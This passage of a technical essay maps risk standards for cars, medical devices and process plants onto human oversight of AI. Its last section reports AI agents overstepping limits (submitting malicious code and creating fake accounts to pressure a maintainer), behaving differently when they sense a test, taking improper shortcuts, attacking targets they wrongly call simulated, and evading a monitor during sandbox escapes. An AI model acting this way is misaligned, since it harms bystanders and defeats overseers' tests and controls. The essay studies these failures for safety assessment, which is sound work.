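These are the kind of numbers that Article 14 lacks, but they need checking against each other. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so a 99% success rate would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. Even that stricter limit may be too loose. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, while the paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so only one error in a thousand could lead to such an event.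 A C2 rating means the driver can be expected to prevent perhaps nine in ten, and something else has to prevent most of the rest.

### Taking the driver away

A supervised driving aid and a driverless car may use the same cameras and similar networks, but a good record with the first is weak evidence that the second is safe. Suppose a driving aid makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and drivers correct 99% of them. It would crash once every 1,000,000 km with a driver, but the same system would crash every 10,000 km without one. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, calls the idea of developing a driving aid into a fully self-driving car a "false summit". Waymo is criticising a competitor's strategy, but the arithmetic supports at least the warning.

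Each standard deals with the missing driver differently:

| Standard | With a supervising driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The driver's reactions can lower the ASIL | Controllability has no direct meaning, so analysts may assume C3 |
| ISO 21448 | Developers consider misuse and how well the driver can cope | Developers set a limit on the remaining risk and test against it in many scenarios |
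| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI part meets the requirements it receives | The same, but the requirements will usually be stricter |
| UL 4600 | Out of scope | A safety case covers the vehicle and everything its safety relies on |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Out of scope | Requirements cover risk criteria, design, testing and operation |

Some of ISO 21448's principles for accepting risk compare the automated function with a competent human driver or an existing system. For the comparison with a driver, a company needs evidence of how often ordinary drivers crash on the same roads, rather than how fast its customers react.

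Shinde and colleagues would keep the controllability column of ISO 26262 and fill it with something else. Besides the car's fallback system, which they rate from T0 (best) to T3, they consider whether people outside can anticipate what the car will do. A pedestrian who understands that a car is about to stop can avoid harm, much as a driver could. The combined class is

C = min(3, T + Δ),

where Δ is 0 if the car is predictable, 1 if it is unpredictable in some conditions, and 2 if it is systematically so. A truck that can usually reach the hard shoulder (T = 1) but sometimes brakes in ways that confuse cyclists (Δ = 1) gets C2.

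They offer this as supplementary evidence and do not change the official ASIL procedure. Their most useful rule for a mapping forbids counting the same fallback twice. If a company uses its emergency stopping system to argue for a lower ASIL, it can't normally count that system again as the measure that satisfies the ASIL.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody supervises the driving, and leaves out drivers' vigilance and their ability to take over. A company therefore can't use it to justify relying on a Level 3 driver, though it does cover whether the car does its part in a handover correctly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard gives latitude to the people who write a safety case, since they define "safe" and then argue that they have achieved it. The standard's long lists of prompts help them consider unusual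 conditions, but a reviewer should look at the definition before the evidence.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (TS 5083, 2025) requires a company to define its criteria for acceptable risk and to check its assumptions about the world outside the driving system. Its contents list includes training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. The operating company takes over some of the driver's former tasks, such as talking to a firefighter.

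### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, a person in a control room responds to requests from the car or suggests a route, while the car still does the driving. This works well when a car has stopped behind a delivery van and cannot determine whether it may cross a solid line, because the person can take a minute to look at the camera images without the situation getting worse.

Remote support can't replace a driver's reflexes. Some distracted drivers needed ten seconds to return their attention to the road, even though they were already in the car. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in that time. The vehicle therefore has to brake, steer and reach a safe stop with its own equipment, even if it has lost its connection.

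Assistance that begins with a request from the car also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no basis for requesting help. Such situations will continue to occur as fleets grow. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes cars in 15 US cities encountering events for which they have no scripted response.

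Requests can also arrive all at once. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and 200 cars request help together. If ten remote assistants each need two minutes per request, the last car waits 40 minutes. Stopping in the lane may be safe for one car but dangerous when 200 do it, particularly if they block an ambulance. UL 4600 covers services and support processes, so a company that relies on remote staff for safety has to include their number, training, workload and data connection in its safety case.

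For a driverless car, a mapping should therefore divide "the overseer can intervene" by how much time each hazard allows. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the mapping should count only the on-board brake as a safeguard, not remote staff. If a police officer gives a hand signal, the car must recognise it and stay stopped by itself, and a remote assistant can then help it decide where to go. Only the assistant's help is human oversight, and it works only if the car has stayed stopped.

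## What changes when the overseer is a clinician?

Clinicians should be among the best overseers an AI system can have. A radiologist has trained for years to find what the system is meant to detect, and usually has minutes to look at a head scan, whereas a driver may have seconds to react. Even so, ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, ranks instructions and training for users last among the ways to control a risk.

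### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. It uses the term "hazardous situation" for the point at which a hazard can hurt someone. According to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*, the standard covers harm in normal use as well as after a fault. A scanner tool therefore needs only one standard for both, whereas carmakers need ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functions that work as designed but not well enough.

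BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, explains the order in which a manufacturer has to consider controls:

1. **Safe design**, such as live parts that nobody can touch.
2. **Protective measures**, such as covers, barriers and alarms.
3. **Information for safety**, such as warnings, instructions and training.

The manufacturer moves down the list only when the options above are impossible or don't reduce the risk enough. It must then verify that each control is in place, works and hasn't created a new risk. If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the remaining options are to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. According to Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, laws as well as standards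 fix this order.

An instruction in the manual for the radiologist to check every scan is information for safety, so it ranks lowest among risk controls. Software that blocks anyone from signing a report before opening the images would be a protective measure. The boundary between the two isn't always obvious. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, while the Johner Institute lists a pop-up warning about two interacting drugs as information.

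Some general approaches reverse ISO 14971's order, which puts design first and information and training last. Kandikatla and Radeljić call for the most human involvement where the risk is highest, and Gaube and colleagues observe that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. The AI Act is closer to ISO 14971. Its Article 9(5) uses the same order, and Article 14 aims human oversight particularly at the risks that remain. A manufacturer whose risk file starts by relying on the radiologist to catch errors has therefore misread both the Act and the standard.

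ISO (2026) notes that general AI standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 define "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This can cause confusion, because a column headed "risk" may mean different things in a hospital's AI register and a manufacturer's risk file.

### Software, usability and machine learning

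Two other standards supply much of the evidence. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle and sorts software into classes A to C by how badly a failure could injure someone. It also requires a risk process that complies with ISO 14971, according to Simplexity's *11 Steps to Performing a Robust Product Risk Analysis*. IEC 62366-1 covers usability and requires the manufacturer to identify mistakes users could make with the interface and to test the finished design with people like those who will use it.

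Article 14(4)(b) and (c), on automation bias and interpreting output, match IEC 62366-1 better than anything in IEC 62304. The override in item (d) needs both standards, because the code has to work and the radiologist has to be able to find the control.

The current guidance on machine learning is ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published on 19 June 2026. It draws on an earlier guide that the US medical instrumentation association AAMI (2023) issued with BSI. The guidance adds no new requirements or process to ISO 14971. In the final draft, ISO calls human oversight "critical" for devices that can select and carry out a treatment with little or no action by the user. The draft also recommends a broad risk team, including someone who knows the clinical workflow and someone who can judge how explanations affect the way people use the device.

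The draft advises developers to set the model's acceptance criteria before testing it, since the results could otherwise influence the criteria. It also advises keeping them separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model may reach its target of finding 95% of bleeds without anyone having decided whether the harm to patients from missing the other 5% is tolerable.

The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. This could exclude the head-scan tool that Gaube and colleagues describe, because its outputs include a pre-worded report. If a language model writes that report, the manufacturer still has to follow ISO 14971, but the guidance written for machine learning no longer applies.

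### The head-scan tool under ISO 14971

The tool checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. It moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list, highlights regions and shows a probability. Gaube and colleagues list its failure modes, and the table below shows how four of them could appear in a risk file.

| Hazardous situation | Possible control | Residual risk | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
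| The tool misses a bleed, and the radiologist is reassured and misses it too | Design: the tool never labels a scan "normal" | Bleeds that both miss | A reading test with planted misses |
| A patient whose bleed the tool missed waits behind flagged patients | Protective: a maximum wait for unflagged scans | Delay within the limit | Waiting times for missed bleeds |
| A false flag leads to unnecessary treatment | Protective: a radiologist confirms the finding before treatment starts | False flags that the radiologist accepts | A reading test with planted false flags |
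| Images never reach the AI server, and the missing flag looks like a negative result | Protective: the list shows "not analysed" | Failures that the display doesn't detect | A test with the connection cut |

The second row is easy to miss, because the radiologist may read the scan perfectly when its turn comes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centres, reports that AI services found 95.91% of bleeds but also flagged 12.65% of scans without one. In a queue of 100 scans, ten of them with bleeds, a tool with these error rates would flag about 21, more than half of them wrongly. A patient with a missed bleed could drop from first place to 22nd, behind the flagged scans. At five minutes a scan, that adds an hour and three-quarters to the wait.

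The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised this risk when it created a category for triage software. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists this risk among five, along with the danger that clinicians will use a notification as a diagnosis. Software in this category may not mark a location in the image, so the tool in the example, which highlights regions, wouldn't qualify. Nor may the software remove a scan from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every patient. These limits resemble safe design, since they leave the radiologist's ordinary reading in place.

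For all five risks, FDA prescribes the same two kinds of control: design testing and labelling. Manufacturers must show effective triage, for instance through faster review, and report performance for important patient groups. None of the listed controls explicitly requires testing whether clinicians notice when a notification is wrong or missing.

### Estimating what remains

Suppose radiologists working alone miss 2% of bleeds, or 20 in 1,000, and a correct flag halves this rate. If the tool flags 960 of the 1,000 bleeds, the radiologists will miss about 10 of those. The tool then increases the total number of missed bleeds only if they also miss more than about 26% of the 40 it didn't flag.

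In the multicentre study, radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, which puts their miss rate for such cases below about 6.4% with 95% confidence. At that rate, the number of missed bleeds in the example falls from 20 to about 12 at most.

The study calls the errors completely complementary because the AI also detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. This result is weaker than it sounds, since with about 1,100 bleeds and such low error rates, even independent errors would produce only about half a shared miss on average. The study's title also describes the radiologists as AI-assisted. If they could see the AI's flags when they read those 12 scans, they rejected 12 correct warnings, and giving radiologists the tool would not by itself produce the near-perfect combined result that the study projects.

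Misses that nobody notices are harder to count. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans, each read by two radiologists and three AI products. Adjudicators reviewed the 385 scans that at least one reader or product had marked positive, and confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. The study counted the other 3,517 scans as negative. Those would include any bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed, so a residual risk calculated this way is a minimum.

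### Clinicians with wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice are much less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

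| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Choosing one category on a rating scale is also a stricter test than deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. Even so, if senior radiologists agreed with more than half of the AI's mistakes, "a senior radiologist reviews the output" would be a poor entry in a risk file.

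Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy in a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. Participants kept about 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its correct advice only 10% of the time when their own answer was wrong. A test for clinicians, like the gas plant's simulator trial, therefore needs cases where the tool is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

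Labelling advice as coming from an AI or a person is unlikely to help much. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others, inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

A more promising idea is to have clinicians commit to their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each and then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

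In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician held firm in 31. Physicians who thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random, so those questions may have been harder. But citations are supposed to help clinicians check the output, and here their apparent support for the AI was associated with the most important failure, a physician abandoning a correct answer.

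The overseer's error rate also depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, 46% about tiny ones, and only 21% about benign masses. A manufacturer that tested only false alarms about large deposits could claim three times as much protection as patients with benign masses would get.

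### What the clinician knows

Most of these experiments put clinicians at a disadvantage by giving them little information beyond what the AI receives. The head-scan tool receives images and perhaps limited clinical data. The radiologist may also have earlier scans, and can phone the emergency department to learn that the patient had brain surgery last week. Gaube and colleagues list post-surgical changes among the tool's weak points. This knowledge gives the radiologist some of the independence that engineers require between layers of protection, which a better model can't provide without the same information.

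Clinicians can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 6,928 past patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the treating clinicians' decisions, but in some kinds of complex case this advantage shrank significantly and may have disappeared. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. When the advice was poor, they often picked a better treatment that was close to the recommended one.

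This is good evidence against assuming that clinicians simply obey, but weaker evidence for the tool, because unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with the tool. The study also tested two formats meant to leave physicians more freedom, a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid. Both did worse than the single recommendation, but the difference was significant only for the options to avoid. Listing "shows several options" in a risk file as a control for automation bias would therefore have been a mistake, of the kind ISO 14971 is meant to prevent by requiring evidence that controls work.

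Self-reports can't provide that evidence. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the tool when it disagreed with their first impression, but the readers in the mammogram study might have said the same. The survey is more useful on workload. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third thought the time they took outweighed the tool's benefits. In one study included in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a false flag added a median of 74 seconds to reading a scan, which is time taken from other patients.

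The order of controls doesn't have to mean distrust of clinicians. Radiologists were reading head scans long before the AI arrived, so their ordinary reading is part of the baseline, not a control the manufacturer added. The risk estimate can include that reading as long as the tool leaves it unchanged. If the hospital installs the tool to halve the reading time, the baseline has changed and someone has to estimate the risk again.

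### Updates and the hospital's capacity

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to review information from their devices' use and act on it. BSI's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* says the machine-learning guidance extends this to model drift and retraining. The hospital's counterpart is systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many patients.

An update can disrupt both. In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance approval for certain future changes under a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) creates a device category with such a plan, based on Caption Health software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The manufacturer must document the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks.

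One risk FDA lists is that users will misunderstand a change and misuse the device. Part of the remedy is labelling that includes a version history and explains how the manufacturer will inform users. This is again information for safety, which works only if someone at the hospital reads the notice, understands what it means for local patients and tells the night shift. Gaube and colleagues list limited resources, dependence on the vendor and poor IT among the constraints on systemic oversight.

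Even a well-staffed hospital may have too few patients to notice that an AI tool has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to flag bleeds on 5,000 head scans a year, and 5% of the scans show one. If an update doubled the tool's miss rate from 4% to 8%, expected misses would rise from 0.8 to 1.7 a month, which staff reviewing the figures monthly could easily put down to chance. Over a full year, the rise from 10 to 20 would be easier to see, but only if radiologists had recorded every bleed the tool missed. The manufacturer could spot the change much sooner by pooling records from 50 hospitals. A mapping should therefore make the hospital responsible for recording disagreements between radiologists and the tool, and the manufacturer responsible for analysing them and reporting back by a deadline.

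Hospitals may have to take on more of this work. In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from premarket notification under certain conditions. In its comments, the American College of Radiology suggests that accreditation could add safeguards beyond oversight of the manufacturer or device. An accreditor could ask to see the hospital's log of disagreements and ask who on the night shift has the authority to switch the tool off.

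## Do the standards' assumptions hold for general-purpose models and agents?

The head-scan tool only looks for bleeding. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can attempt almost any task described in words. An agent uses such a model to work through many steps by itself, running programs or sending commands. Sector bodies have mostly excluded or restricted both. The machine-learning guidance for medical devices excludes generative AI, and EASA's latest draft allows language models only under strict limits on criticality.

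Sector standards rest on four assumptions about a component. These assumptions are easy to overlook because ordinary equipment, such as a shutdown valve, satisfies all four.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Shutdown valve |
|---|---|---|
| A stated function | The SIL, which applies to one function | Closes on command |
| A bounded operational domain | The choice of test conditions | Has a rated range of pressure and temperature |
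| Controlled versions | Whether old test results still count | Has a part number and a record of modifications |
| Behaviour under test that represents behaviour in service | The failure rate | Cannot tell a proof test from a leak |

Suppose the gas plant gives its operators a language model that answers questions about alarms, and later an agent that can also change pressure settings.

### Function, domain and version

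"Answers operators' questions" is too broad to count as a function, since it covers both translating a manual and deciding whether an alarm is real. The plant could replace the chat window with a button that sends one fixed question and the current detector readings. Engineers could then apply Ladkin's test and show that the model answers that question accurately.

A fixed request doesn't limit an agent in the same way, because the agent chooses its own intermediate steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, but the maintainer had nothing to do with the task.

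The domain is hard to bound for similar reasons. EASA's approach divides conditions into cells, and ten conditions already produce ten billion cells. A question of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 could take 10⁶⁰ forms, and although most are nonsense, nobody can list the ones that aren't. The button helps here too, because a fixed question has only the domain of the detectors. For an agent, the domain includes every system it can reach, so the plant has to set the boundary through network access and account permissions rather than rely on written instructions alone. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

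Version control is the easiest of the four to restore. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour in use as a function of the model, the software around it and the context. A model's version number therefore doesn't identify what the plant tested. A new tool, a reworded instruction or a longer stored history can change the answers without changing the version number. The plant could freeze all of these by contract or by running the model on its own computers, but it would then have to do without later improvements or repeat its tests for each one.

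### When a test looks like a test

The fourth assumption is the least likely to hold. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. A component that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, in which case the measured failure rate would be wrong for the plant.

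The 96% does not show that this happened, since a model can consider the possibility without changing its behavior. Not all such thoughts bear on safety, since a model may guess that someone is checking whether it can follow instructions rather than whether it will go along with a harmful request. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) points out that the overall rate can change while the part relevant to safety changes differently or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

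Direct comparisons of models' behaviour in tests and in real use have given mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

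Tests may also make a model look better behaved than it is, in which case a safety engineer could not treat the results as a cautious estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong blogger peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. This may be compatible with the finding that tests make models look worse, because the line also hints at the objective. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, it suggests that test results may not carry over between versions. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%), so tests of the older model would not have revealed the problem.

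A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

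A gas plant holds regular drills, so an agent there could plausibly classify a real leak as an exercise. An STPA analyst should add this misclassification to the scenarios in which a shutdown comes too late. Telling the agent which alarms are drills would not be a safe remedy, because the drills would then provide no evidence of how it would respond to a real leak.

### What a test result can still support

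Vishwarupe and colleagues give a simple way to work out which claims survive. Let P*ₜ* be the rate of some behaviour under test and P*ₛ* its rate in service. The evaluation differential is

ED = P*ₜ* − P*ₛ*.

In their example, a model behaves deceptively in 5% of test cases, and the acceptable limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses deception by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in service is 5% + 20% = 25%. The model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. The 20-point gap is an assumption, but a much smaller gap would matter at the gas plant. In the earlier calculation, an AI adviser made the plant safer only if it was wrong in fewer than about 5.9% of leaks. If its measured error rate were 5%, a gap of one percentage point would make the plant less safe than it would be with no adviser.

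Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the gap between test and real performance. A model that passes every recognisable test and fails every real case would score 50% on an equal mixture of the two, and so would a model that passes half of each. An evaluator therefore has to measure each setting separately, which is difficult when the real event is rare. At 0.1 leaks a year, the plant would wait ten years on average to observe one.

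The best substitute is probably to replay recorded alarms in the live system's exact format, mixed with ordinary work. The plant needed a similar precaution in its operator trials. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists fixed tests as only one method, alongside monitoring in use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

If a model blames a faulty detector during one simulated leak, the result shows that it can make that mistake, whether or not it inferred that the leak was simulated. A hundred correct answers are much weaker evidence of how often it would make the mistake in service. Tests therefore give stronger grounds for rejecting a use of these models than for approving one.

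### Pass rates without severity

Even if a system behaved exactly the same in service as in testing, most AI safety benchmarks would not yield the numbers a sector standard needs. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks against safety engineering criteria. They found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. An entry such as "passes the safety benchmark" therefore gives neither the frequency nor the consequence of harm, the two terms in the usual risk formula.

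Yu and colleagues propose a partial repair, which is to weight each failure rate by how often the situation occurs:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

This formula has the same form as layer of protection analysis, with prevalence as the demand rate and the share of unrefused requests as the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The table applies it to their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model.

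| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence among real queries | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The last two results differ from those in the paper, which gives 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The paper's values don't follow from the formula, and they reverse the order of the two categories. Either set of values supports the main point that exposure can differ several hundredfold between categories even when refusal rates all exceed 80%. The formula still leaves out severity. An unrefused question about self-harm is much rarer than one about sex, but it could lead to a death.

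### Frontier frameworks beside risk standards

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers of the most capable models published their own frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in reporting requirements. A plant that buys a language model may well receive the developer's framework as evidence of safety.

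Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety frameworks and standards*, compared such frameworks with international risk management standards. Unlike the standards, the frameworks name particular frontier risks, specify events that trigger a new evaluation, and set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a company has to respond. Some also provide for incident reporting and outside assessment. The standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes sectors, but they are often abstract and are revised too slowly to keep up with AI.

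The frameworks often leave more basic matters implicit: what counts as risk, why a threshold is where it is, and how a test result relates to severity and likelihood. The last omission matters most for a sector mapping. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of hacking skill, and the company's threshold is 50%. The plant's operators can't convert either figure into accidents per year without knowing how often someone would use the model against a plant, how likely the attack would be to succeed, and what damage would follow. The threshold also concerns what the model could do for an attacker, while a SIL concerns how reliably a function protects people, so a model could be far below every threshold and still give operators bad advice about gas.

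Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of document, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly does this. Under its Measure 4.1, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, the Code also requires safety margins, as well as measures to keep models from deliberately underperforming in tests. These measurable thresholds resemble the plant's target of 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, but they apply to large-scale risks from the model as a whole, so the plant still has to do its own calculation for a gas leak.

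### An outside review of a developer's safety case

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield co-developed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Two of their findings are directly relevant to sector standards.

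One objection is that DeepMind's case has weak grounds for relying on human oversight. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers object that the case doesn't specify what the oversight consists of. An AI system can also work faster than an employee, produce more than people can review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. The reviewers cite the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. This is a counterexample to the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but it is weaker evidence about DeepMind's own controls, which might have stopped such an update.

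The reviewers also found that the case relies on tests of the product, without assurance of the process and organisation behind it. They point out that aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and medical devices never treat product testing as sufficient. In IEC 61508, for instance, a SIL also governs working procedures. The equivalent for a language model might be records of who approved each change, how the developer investigates incidents, and who can delay a release.

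DeepMind had listed several possible defeaters, including some about oversight, but argued that the case would still hold for the near future. It could also comment on a draft of the review. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed a decision to deploy the model or was purely research, but they judged it by the standard for deployment. A research paper about one argument would not normally include evidence about an organisation. A plant engineer who received the case from a supplier would still have to apply the stricter deployment standard.

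### Keeping the model out

One response to these problems is to keep general-purpose models out of safety functions. The plant could let a language model summarise shift reports but not comment on alarms, and claim no risk reduction from it in any calculation. The plant's safety case would then not depend on any of the four assumptions.

The most obvious drawback of excluding a model is that operators would lose its help. In the earlier example, an unaided operator and the automatic shutdown allowed 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. With an adviser that was wrong in only 2% of leaks, the operator's layer would fail in 6.7% of demands instead of 10%, and the frequency would drop by a third, to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. A plant that excluded such a model would forgo that reduction. But the plant can't easily find out whether its model is that good, because the 2% error rate would have to hold in service.

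Excluding the model also takes continuing effort. An operator who is unsure about an alarm may ask a chatbot anyway, so the plant needs rules, training and checks. A ban that covers only the control room would not stop engineers from using the same model to write shutdown logic or draft a hazard analysis, which TR 5469 treats as a separate usage level.

### Building protection around it

The alternative is to let the model act but rely on conventional equipment to prevent harm, as in the supervisor architecture described earlier. A pressure interlock, for example, can block a dangerous setting whether it came from a person or an agent. Barrett and colleagues note that conventional systems that could cause severe harm need several layers of defence and specialised development practices.

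The protection has to be conventional because a second AI model is not yet a dependable substitute. In one AISI experiment, an automated monitor checked only the agent's actions for attempts to break out of a simulated sandbox. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it doesn't predict how often escapes would happen in use. But a failure rate of 0.45 is far above the 0.1 limit for a protection layer to earn any credit. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

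Conventional protection is expensive partly because an agent that acts often can place frequent demands on it. Suppose the agent changes pressure settings 10,000 times a year, and one change in 1,000 would be dangerous without the interlock, so the interlock faces ten demands a year. Suppose also that the interlock has 0.01 undetected dangerous failures a year and an annual test, like the shutdown system described earlier. If demands were rare, its PFD of 0.005 would put it in the SIL 2 band. With ten demands a year, most failures would lead to an accident before the next test could reveal them, and the plant could expect about 0.009 accidents a year, or 90 times its target.

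Since the function is now in frequent use, IEC 61508 classifies it by failures per hour. Its rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ puts it in the SIL 1 band, just outside SIL 2. To meet the target, the plant would need an interlock near the strict end of SIL 3. Alternatively, it could keep the current interlock and require that at most one in 500,000 of the agent's changes be dangerous. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million test changes with no dangerous ones, and the results would be valid only if the agent behaved the same way in service.

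An easier option is to use a simple limiter, which the agent cannot alter, to restrict it to a range of settings that are safe in every combination. TR 5469 warns that tight limits can make the AI so much less useful that there is little reason to install it.

Equipment can measure pressure or gas concentration without the model, but it can't measure the quality of a written recommendation. An interlock can therefore limit how an agent operates a valve, but it can't prevent a language model from misleading an operator. The nearest equivalent for advice is a fixed procedure like the two-detector shutdown rule described earlier. If no measurement or rule can catch a dangerous error in time, the plant should keep the model out of that decision.
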